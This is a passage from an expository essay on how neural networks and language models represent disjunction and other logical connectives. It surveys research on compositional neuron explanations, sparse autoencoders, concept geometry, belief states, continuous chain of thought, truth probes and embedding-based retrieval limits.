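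The search methods also miss good formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring formula of a given length. The usual search missed that formula for 9 per cent of neurons in one image network, 23 per cent in another and 39 per cent in a third. The better formulas scored only slightly higher. In the first network, the average score for the affected neurons rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

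Some formulas with different meanings had the same score. For one neuron, the usual search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the new algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The formulas differ only for ball pits in dining rooms, and the images contained none. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula because the first places a restriction on ball pits that no image tests.

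### Cows, and horses on dark nights

An OR in a neuron's formula is only weak evidence that the neuron represents a disjunction. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) gives the standard result that any on-off function of on-off inputs can be written as ANDs joined by ORs, so we can write an OR formula for almost any neuron, whatever it represents. We need a way to tell whether the alternatives in the formula are part of what the neuron's activity means or only a list of what triggers it.

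In the philosophy of mind, Jerry Fodor called the same difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a person enters a certain mental state whenever she sees a cow, and also when she sees a horse on a dark night. We would like to say that the state means "cow" and that she is mistaken about the horse. But if a state means whatever causes it, hers means "cow, or horse on a dark night", and she has made no mistake. On this view, nobody could misidentify anything. A formula that lists a neuron's triggers has the same defect, because every false alarm counts as a correct detection.

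The philosopher Fred Dretske responded that a state's meaning depends on what caused it while the person was learning. For an artificial network, those causes would be the training data. Fodor objected that a horse on a dark night would also have caused the state if one had come along during the learning period. The same objection applies to the ball pits, since the images don't show how the neuron would respond to a ball pit in a dining room.

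Fodor's own solution, published in 1987, was that errors depend on correct uses but not the other way round. Horses on dark nights cause the state only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too. But better eyesight would break the link with horses and leave the link with cows intact. If neither link depends on the other, the state really is disjunctive.

This is hard to test on a person, but researchers can test something similar on a network. They could show the neuron that seems to detect vertical rails a bus with its rails painted out, and then a plain row of railings. If it responds to the railings but not the bus, then buses, cradles and fire escapes trigger it only because they have rails. For the neuron n, by contrast, cutting the connection from either A or B leaves its response to the other unchanged. n is therefore disjunctive by Fodor's criterion, even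 though a later layer that also receives m can tell A from B.

Mu and Andreas made changes of this general kind. They used their formulas to choose words and image patches as triggers, and could predictably change the networks' answers by inserting them. Russin and colleagues note that, in principle, the internal states of Evans's two speakers could reveal which of them knows the rules and which has memorised the sentences. Researchers can examine a network's internal states as well as its behaviour.

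### Splitting activity into learned features

Because single neurons so often have several triggers, many researchers now look for features in combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activation patterns as sums of a few features. Its encoder turns a pattern x into a list of activations, none of them negative, and usually many more of them than there are neurons. Its decoder multiplies each activation by a learned pattern of length 1 and adds the results to get x′, a reconstruction of x. In a common version, training minimises

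|x − x′|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …),

where |x − x′| is the length of the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The second part is a penalty on the total activation, and the number λ sets how heavily it counts. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of 512 neurons into about 4,000 features, many of them much easier to interpret than the neurons.

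The autoencoder would work well on neurons n and m if A and B rarely occur together. It could learn one feature in the direction (1,1) and another in the direction (1,−1), and the apparent disjunction would disappear.

But the penalty can cause the autoencoder to merge features that the network represents separately. If each picture contains one coloured shape, the earlier code with one unit each for "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" represents a red triangle as (1,0,1,0), a pattern of length √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder can reconstruct this pattern from two features with activations of 1 each. It can also learn "red triangle" as a single feature and reconstruct the pattern from one activation of 1.41.

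| Input | Active features | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| red triangle | "red" (1), "triangle" (1) | 2 |
| red triangle | "red triangle" (1.41) | 1.41 |
| dog | "animal" (1), "what makes it a dog" (1) | 2 |
| dog | "dog" (1.41), with "animal" inactive | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the red triangle perfectly, and with two colours and two shapes both need four features. The penalty therefore favours the dictionary with a feature for each coloured shape. That dictionary has no feature for "red", so a researcher who wants to detect red things has to look for "red triangle" or "red square", although the original network has a single unit for red. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary needs 20 features to represent them separately and 100 to represent every combination, so a small dictionary cannot merge everything. A larger dictionary can, and may replace a few general features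 with many specific ones.

The last two rows of the table show how a general feature may fail to fire. Suppose that the network represents an ordinary animal as (1,0) and a dog as (1,1), where the second number distinguishes dogs. If the autoencoder learns a feature for the whole pattern (1,1), it can leave its "animal" feature inactive whenever there is a dog. Every input that activates "animal" is an animal, so the label looks correct. But an inactive "animal" feature doesn't mean that there is no animal, so the reliable test is the disjunction "animal feature or dog feature". In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption. They found that features for the first letter of a word failed to fire on some words that had more specific features.

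The arithmetic shows what the penalty favours, but not how often it has this effect in large models. Other training methods penalise the number of active features instead of their total activation, but here they also favour one active feature over two.

Some directions may not stand for a property. *Relational Composition* discusses "ID" vectors, which might tie properties to an object without describing it, as vander Nat's reference values do. Such a vector would have no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs. A formula for the inputs that activate it would be a long list joined by OR, whose items had nothing in common except that the network marked them with the same vector.

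### Categories and their members

A feature for "animal" has to respond to many alternatives, such as dogs, cats and owls. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) investigated how language models represent such categories. In the last step of these models, each word in the vocabulary has a vector, and the word's probability is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between that vector and the model's activation pattern.

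Park and colleagues define the vector v for "animal" by its effect on the output. Adding it must make animal words more probable without changing the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal, such as mammals and birds. If the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are d and c, adding v multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

exp(v · d − v · c).

This factor is 1 only if the two dot products are equal, so a perfect "animal" vector has the same dot product with every animal word. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every other word is zero.

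A vector for "animal" tests for "dog or cat or owl or any other animal" without containing the pattern of any one of them. In two dimensions, "dog" might be (1,1), "owl" (1,−1) and "animal" (1,0). Dog and owl then share the first number and differ in the second. Features A and B produced the same two patterns in neurons n and m. The arithmetic is the same whether a neuron detects a category, such as animals, or responds to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and car windows. The four numbers in the two patterns don't show whether the things they represent have anything in common.

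In the toy example, the step from "animal" to "dog" is (0,1), which is at right angles to the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues derive this relation in general. They also represent a choice between kinds, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a shape with one corner for each kind. They estimated vectors in two families of language models for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and report that the vectors fit the theory.

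*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that these right angles and shapes occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. To see how this could happen, suppose bread, caviar, diamonds and gravel are each represented by a unit vector along a separate axis, and any group by the average of its members. The group of all four is (¼,¼,¼,¼), and the group of bread and gravel is (½,0,0,½). The step from the larger group to the smaller is (¼,−¼,−¼,¼). Its dot product with the larger group is zero, so the two are at right angles even though bread and gravel do not form a natural category. Park and colleagues estimate their vectors by a more elaborate method, so this example illustrates the objection but does not prove it.

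The shapes are even weaker evidence. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that in several models three languages of one family form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. But any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) also notes that networks trained only to classify things tend to place their categories at the corners of such shapes.

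Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchical geometry is real, but attribute it to which words occur near each other. "Tree" occurs more often with "plant" than with the more distant "organism". In their sample of organisms, a measure of association between two words falls by a factor of about 3.4 for each step between them in the hierarchy. They prove that word vectors learned from such statistics first separate broad groups, such as animals and plants, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They find the same order in word2vec, a much simpler system than a language model, and in the word vectors of the language model Gemma 2B. A direction for "animal" can therefore arise from the statistics of text, even if the model has no special mechanism for categories.

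A category could also be a region. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines a concept by a list of attributes, each of which cuts the space in two. "Bird and predator" is the region where the attributes of both hold, such as flying and hunting. For "or", Xiong looks for the most specific concept that covers both. This concept can be too broad. For example, if "jadeite or nephrite" is defined by the toughness and colour the two share, it also includes serpentine.

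Xiong's numerical measure also seems to reverse the two connectives. It scores each concept on each attribute, then takes the smaller score for "and" and the larger for "or". If "bird" scores 1 for flying and 0 for hunting, and "predator" scores 0 and 1, then "bird or predator" scores (1,1). But something that flies and hunts is a bird of prey, which is both a bird and a predator, so a good match with (1,1) would be better evidence for "bird and predator".

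### What later layers do with the state

The philosopher Ruth Millikan has argued that what a state means depends on the systems that use it as well as on what causes it. This suggests a way to distinguish cases with the same arithmetic. If n detects a category, some later units should use n without m, because their output depends on whether there is an animal but not on which kind. If n carries two unrelated features, later units should use n and m together to recover A or B individually. "A or B" would then describe n correctly but have no role in the network.

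Interventions can test this. When A is present alone, the pattern is (1,1). Setting n to zero changes it to (0,1), which equals half of A's pattern minus half of B's. Switching off the neuron has therefore weakened the cat's face and introduced a negative amount of car window, so it may disturb behaviour that depends on either. Subtracting (1,1) instead removes A and leaves B at zero. If editing this direction changes outputs about cats cleanly, while editing the neuron muddles them, the direction is the better candidate for what the network uses.

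Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether they could decode categories and whether changing them affected the output. They used only examples that the models answered correctly, and found a direction for each category, such as "part of France". To decode a category, they chose the direction with the largest dot product. To intervene on the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the pattern for "Paris" and added the one for Germany. They counted this as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table gives the proportions for the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

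| | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded correctly | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Intervention succeeded | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Decoding and intervention succeeded almost equally often for places, but decoding succeeded much more often for organisations. The gap was larger in another model, Qwen3 14B, where the researchers decoded the category of organisms correctly in 80 per cent of cases but changed the answer in only 12 per cent. Results also varied between individual examples. The intervention changed the answer for Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but LeBron James remained a basketball player.

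The models answered correctly, so they must have used some internal state to produce the answers. A failed intervention suggests that the decoded direction is not that state, or is only part of it, although the change may also have been too small. Decoding alone would not have shown whether the models used that direction.

An intervention can succeed even if the direction doesn't represent a category cleanly. Sakata and colleagues require only that the new category overtake the old one, so an edit that made the model place Paris in Germany would count as a success even if it also made the model more likely to call Paris a river. Park and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which adding the "animal" vector must not change the relative probabilities of mammals and birds. A vector that passed this test would make all animals more probable without favouring any of them, as a feature for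 a disjunctive category should.

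## Whether language models hold alternatives in one state

The last step of a language model turns an activation pattern into probabilities for the next word. A vector that makes every animal word more probable takes effect in this step. Here the sum of two patterns can act as a pair of alternatives without a separate operation for "or".

### Two words with equal scores

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "cat", "dog", "the" and "ran", and each word has its own direction at right angles to the others. If the current activation pattern is the sum of the "cat" and "dog" directions, with suitable strengths, the words' scores (their dot products with the pattern) are 5, 5, 0 and 0. Softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the total, then gives "cat" a probability of

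e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁵ + 1 + 1) = 148.4 / 298.8 = 0.497.

"Dog" also gets 0.497, and the other two words get 0.003 each. If the model picks its next word at random with these probabilities, it will almost always write "cat" or "dog", so the sum functions as a choice between them in the model's own read-out.

But this works only because no word fits both directions. If "pet" replaces "the" and scores 5 on each direction, the sum gives "pet" a score of 10 and a probability of 0.987. Averaging the two directions' separate probabilities would instead give "cat" and "dog" 0.25 each. Softmax makes the activation pattern an exponential code, in which adding patterns multiplies probabilities, so the sum favours words that fit both directions.

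An equal split between "cat" and "dog" in a model's next-word probabilities is only uncertainty about the next word. A model might produce this split after "She owns a cat and a dog, and the one she got first is the", where the woman owns both animals, or after "She owns either a cat or a dog, and my guess is a", where she may own only one. After "She owns a cat or a dog, so she owns a", the model could be almost certain of "pet", although the text leaves open which animal it is. The next-word probabilities therefore don't determine whether the model represents a conjunction, a disjunction or neither.

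A state with the content "cat or dog" would have to affect more than the next word. For example, if the text later ruled out a cat, the state should lead the model to conclude that the animal is a dog. To find such states, researchers have to look at what a model represents about the source of its text.

### Probabilities over hidden causes

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several states and emits a symbol whenever it moves to the next. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

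One of their example models emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. We can call its three states Zero, One and Random, after what each emits. An observer who has seen no digits gives each state a probability of ⅓. When a digit appears, the observer multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would emit that digit, moves each result to the next state, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

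If the first digit is 1, the model is then in Random with probability ⅔ and in Zero with probability ⅓, because state One always emits a 1 and state Random does so half the time. If a 0 follows, Zero and One become equally likely.

| Digits seen | Zero | One | Random | Next digit is 1 | Digit after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ¾ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

Both observers predict the next digit with the same probabilities. The first is uncertain whether the state is Zero or One, while the second knows the state is Random and is uncertain only about what it will emit. The difference affects their predictions from the second digit onwards.

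Shai and colleagues call a list of probabilities for the hidden states, such as (½, ½, 0), a belief state. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each give one state probability 1. "Zero or One" corresponds to a whole edge of the triangle, because every point on that edge, including (½, ½, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0), gives Random probability 0. A belief state also specifies how probable each alternative is, information that a logical disjunction omits.

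Their main test used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three symbols, whose possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. After training a transformer to predict the next symbol, they fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations in its final layer to the three probabilities in the belief state. The regression reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

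*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes, however, that in Mess3 the belief states and the next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent. A transformer that represented only those probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal.

A second process gives better evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol probabilities. The regression failed on each layer alone but succeeded on the activations of all layers together. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the represented belief states matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer's activations therefore distinguished beliefs that make no difference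 to the next symbol. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives the more general result that nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions about the whole future.

If a linear read-out gives (1, 0, 0) for one pattern and (0, 1, 0) for another, it gives (½, ½, 0) for their average. Because Zero and One can't both hold, the average represents them as alternatives, as in Sahani and Dayan's code for the lamps.

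Shai and colleagues used at most five hidden states and three symbols in their experiments, and they did not test whether the transformers used the belief states to make predictions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* later extended the findings to larger, off-the-shelf language models given long sequences from hidden Markov models. Linear probes trained on 1,000 positions, all at least 15,000 symbols into the sequence, recovered the belief states at 4,000 other positions.

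*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) studies text closer to ordinary language. Researchers steered a teacher model according to eight hidden states, and a student model learned from the resulting text without access to the teacher. A linear read-out of the student's activations recovered a noisy version of the correct probabilities. Its R² was about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often. The paper attributes this gap to the student having learned how each state constrains the next. The gap is small because, after enough text from one state, even the control can identify the active state, which leaves little uncertainty to represent.

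### Feeding a vector back instead of a word

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each time the model chooses a word, it discards the other candidates. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in which the model feeds its final activation pattern back in as the next input instead of choosing a word.

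In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue that such a vector can hold several search paths at once. In their task, the prompt lists one-way connections between the nodes of a graph and names a starting node and two possible destinations, exactly one of which can be reached. The model must identify the reachable one.

They prove that a transformer with two layers can solve this task by adding patterns. Each node has a pattern of length 1, orthogonal to all the others. Suppose the start s has connections to a and b, a has one to c, and b has one to d. The successive thoughts are then

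s

(s + a + b) / √3

(s + a + b + c + d) / √5.

The first layer stores both ends of each connection at that connection's position in the prompt. The second layer takes the dot product of the current thought with the node at the start of each connection. Where the result is positive, it adds the node at the far end to the thought. Threshold units then remove weak noise and give every remaining node the same strength. To answer, the model takes the dot product of the final thought with each destination. The result is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for d and 0 for an unreachable node.

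This takes at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, the largest number of connections needed to get from one node to another. The best known result for a fixed-depth transformer that writes its steps in words requires a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes, but Zhu and colleagues have not proved that written steps can't do better.

They also trained two-layer models from scratch on problems that take three or four steps. Coconut was almost always right, while a model of the same size was right about 75 per cent of the time, with or without a written chain of thought. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A 12-layer model with a written chain of thought reached 83 per cent.

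The trained model's thoughts resembled the sums in the proof, but with unequal weights. At the first step, connections from reachable nodes received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the others. By the fourth step these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while connections on the best route received 2.23. Zhu and colleagues had trained the model on the best route, which may have caused this preference, but it developed a similar one when they instead trained it on randomly chosen nodes at the right distance from the start.

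The sum holds a set of nodes, not a set of paths. If a led to d and b led to c, the third thought would not change. The same loss of information made a red triangle and a blue square indistinguishable from a blue triangle and a red square. The model can do without this information here because the connections are still in the prompt.

The sum is also ambiguous between "and" and "or". It can be read as a conjunction, recording that the search can reach a and can reach b, or as a set of alternatives that the route might pass through. The threshold units compute an "or". A node with connections from both a and b receives twice as much activity as a node with a connection from only one of them, but the units reduce both to the same strength, so a node enters the next thought if it has a connection from a or from b.

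*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains how training could produce such sums. In a simplified two-layer model, the quantity that controls how strongly the search favours particular connections stays bounded during training, so the model continues to search along several connections instead of only one.

Models trained in the usual way may not use combined vectors like this. In a method called Soft Thinking, the model receives an average of the patterns for possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that models given these averages rely mainly on the most probable word. The paper joins the top word from each step into a text and compares this with what the model writes when it always chooses the most probable word. The overlap was much greater than with ordinary random sampling. It calls this the "Greedy Pitfall", because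 the model commits to the line of reasoning it was already most confident in.

These findings are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues, who trained their models to continue from vectors on a task that rewards keeping several nodes active. A model that has always received one word at a time has had no such training. The average of "cat" and "dog" contains both patterns, but if later layers respond only to the stronger one, the model does not hold them as alternatives.

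### Directions for truth

Experiments on true and false statements test "and", "or" and "not" more directly. Researchers give a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record its activations at the end of each one. They look for a direction in these activations that separates the true statements from the false ones. If the model computes the truth of complex statements, a direction found with simple ones should also separate true and false statements that contain "and", "or" or "not".

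Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why this often fails for "not". After subtracting the average for a topic, they approximate the activation pattern of a statement by

τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for a statement with it. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. Suppose that t_G = (1,0) and t_P = (0,2).

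| Statement | Pattern | Reading along (1,2) | Reading along (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements could end up with the direction (1,2), which gets both negated statements wrong. The direction (1,0) classifies all four correctly.

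The second number is positive in both statements about France and negative in both about Australia, so it shows whether the statement would be true without its "not". Vander Nat's procedure for negated predicates uses the same information. It evaluates the predicate without "not" and then swaps TRUE and FALSE. The number may instead reflect only how often "Paris" and "France" occur together.

The balance between the two directions, t_P and t_G, changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each accounted for about 33 per cent. In later layers t_G dominated. So the model seems to represent first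 whether the city and the country match, and then whether the whole statement is true.

Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement gets a higher reading than every true one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* to test all three connectives on six topics, with statements from Bürger and colleagues.

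| | "not" | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 0.98 along t_G, for statements with and without "not" | carries over | carries over |
| Bao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | above 0.5 on 4 of 6 topics | above 0.5 on all topics | above 0.5 on all topics, but clearly lower than "and" on three |
| Poulis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | near 0 in layers 4 to 10, high from the middle layers | high in later layers | no test |

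The results for "not" are better in more capable models. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on statements without "not" also worked on negated statements for none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, but for all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. They suggest that "or" is harder than "and" for Llama 3.1 8B to interpret.

But the test sentences differ in more than the connective. For "and", Bürger and colleagues joined two separate statements about a topic. For "or", in five of the six topics, they gave one object two possible descriptions, such as placing the city of Korla in either Azerbaijan or Russia. At most one description was correct, so these sentences can't distinguish "at least one" from "exactly one". The difference in wording might also explain why "or" scored lower.

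A more serious problem is that a model could get a perfect AUROC without representing either connective. Suppose the reading is the number of true parts in the sentence. True "and" sentences then score 2, and false ones score 1 or 0. In the five topics, true "or" sentences score 1 and false ones score 0. Every true sentence therefore ranks above every false sentence with the same connective.

Requiring the same cut-off for both connectives would reveal a classifier that only counts true parts. In the "and" sentences, each part was true with a probability of about 0.71, so about 41 per cent of the sentences had exactly one true part. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, the classifier would get every "or" sentence right but only 59 per cent of the "and" sentences. With a cut-off between 1 and 2, it would get every "and" sentence right but only half of the "or" sentences. Bürger and colleagues trained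 classifiers with a fixed cut-off, and their own did better on both connectives than two of the standard methods, but that doesn't show that it does more than count.

The results also don't require a special direction for "or". When Bürger and colleagues added "and" and "or" sentences to the training data, their truth direction improved only slightly, and two dimensions still captured most of the variation related to truth. They also found signs of further structure. After they removed these two dimensions, a direction trained on statements about cities no longer worked on other topics, but adding "and" sentences to the training data made it work again on "and" and "or" sentences.

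Poulis and colleagues included a task that involves alternatives without using the word "or". Each statement reads "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" and lists five cities, so any of ten pairs could make it true. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82. In a two-city version, "exactly 2" means "both", so the model can treat the statement as a conjunction. A probe trained on that version reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements.

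These statements are all whole propositions, so vander Nat could accept a model that evaluated them all correctly. The studies by Bao and Poulis also do not show whether the models use the truth directions to produce their answers.

### Searching with a single vector

Search engines that use neural networks often represent a query as one vector and each document as another. They return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query vector. If the query is "jadeite or nephrite", its vector must have larger dot products with the vectors of documents about either mineral than with those of any other documents.

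Too few dimensions can make it impossible for one query vector to rank a chosen set of documents above the rest. Suppose four documents have the vectors (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). A query vector (x, y) gives the first two documents scores of x and −x, and the last two scores of y and −y. At least one of the first two therefore scores zero or less, and at least one of the last two scores zero or more, so no query can rank both of the first two above both of the others. With four dimensions and one unit per document, the query (1,1,0,0) produces that ranking. The same limit applies to the output step of a language model, which compares one activation pattern with a fixed vector for every word.

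Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. They give all vectors length 1 and require every wanted document to score at least 2γ more than every unwanted one. Two queries that return different sets of k documents must then be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the volume of the large ball is (1 + 1/γ)^d times that of a small one, so

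number of possible sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, returning every possible pair requires at least 12 dimensions. Returning every possible set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296 dimensions, or 4,257 with ten million documents. The largest vectors used in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

The proof, however, is about sets of documents. If no vector can return a particular set, the search fails whether the query describes that set with "or", "and" or a single word. "Or" is more likely to cause this failure because it lets people join unrelated things. Weller and colleagues cite a query from an existing test collection, "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", and point out that anyone could create new sets by joining other categories this way.

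Their own test, LIMIT, uses no connectives. Each document lists things that a person likes, and each query is a question about who likes one particular thing. Two documents are relevant to each query, and the 1,000 queries cover nearly every pair of 46 documents. When these 46 were placed among 50,000 documents, the neural search models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the relevant ones in their top 100. With only the 46 documents to search, none of the models reliably included both relevant documents in its top 20.

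The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because Weller and colleagues solved the 46-document version with vectors of only 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly to fit the correct answers. The search models had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, which is more than enough, but they didn't produce vectors that solve the task. Training a search model on similar examples barely helped.

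Systems that don't compress each text into one short vector did better. A traditional method that matches words scored almost perfectly, though its score fell by almost 90 per cent when the documents used synonyms. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly. It had a separate activation pattern for every word position, so no single vector had to represent a whole document or query. An ordinary search engine can also search for jadeite and nephrite separately and merge the results, which avoids putting "jadeite or nephrite" into one vector.
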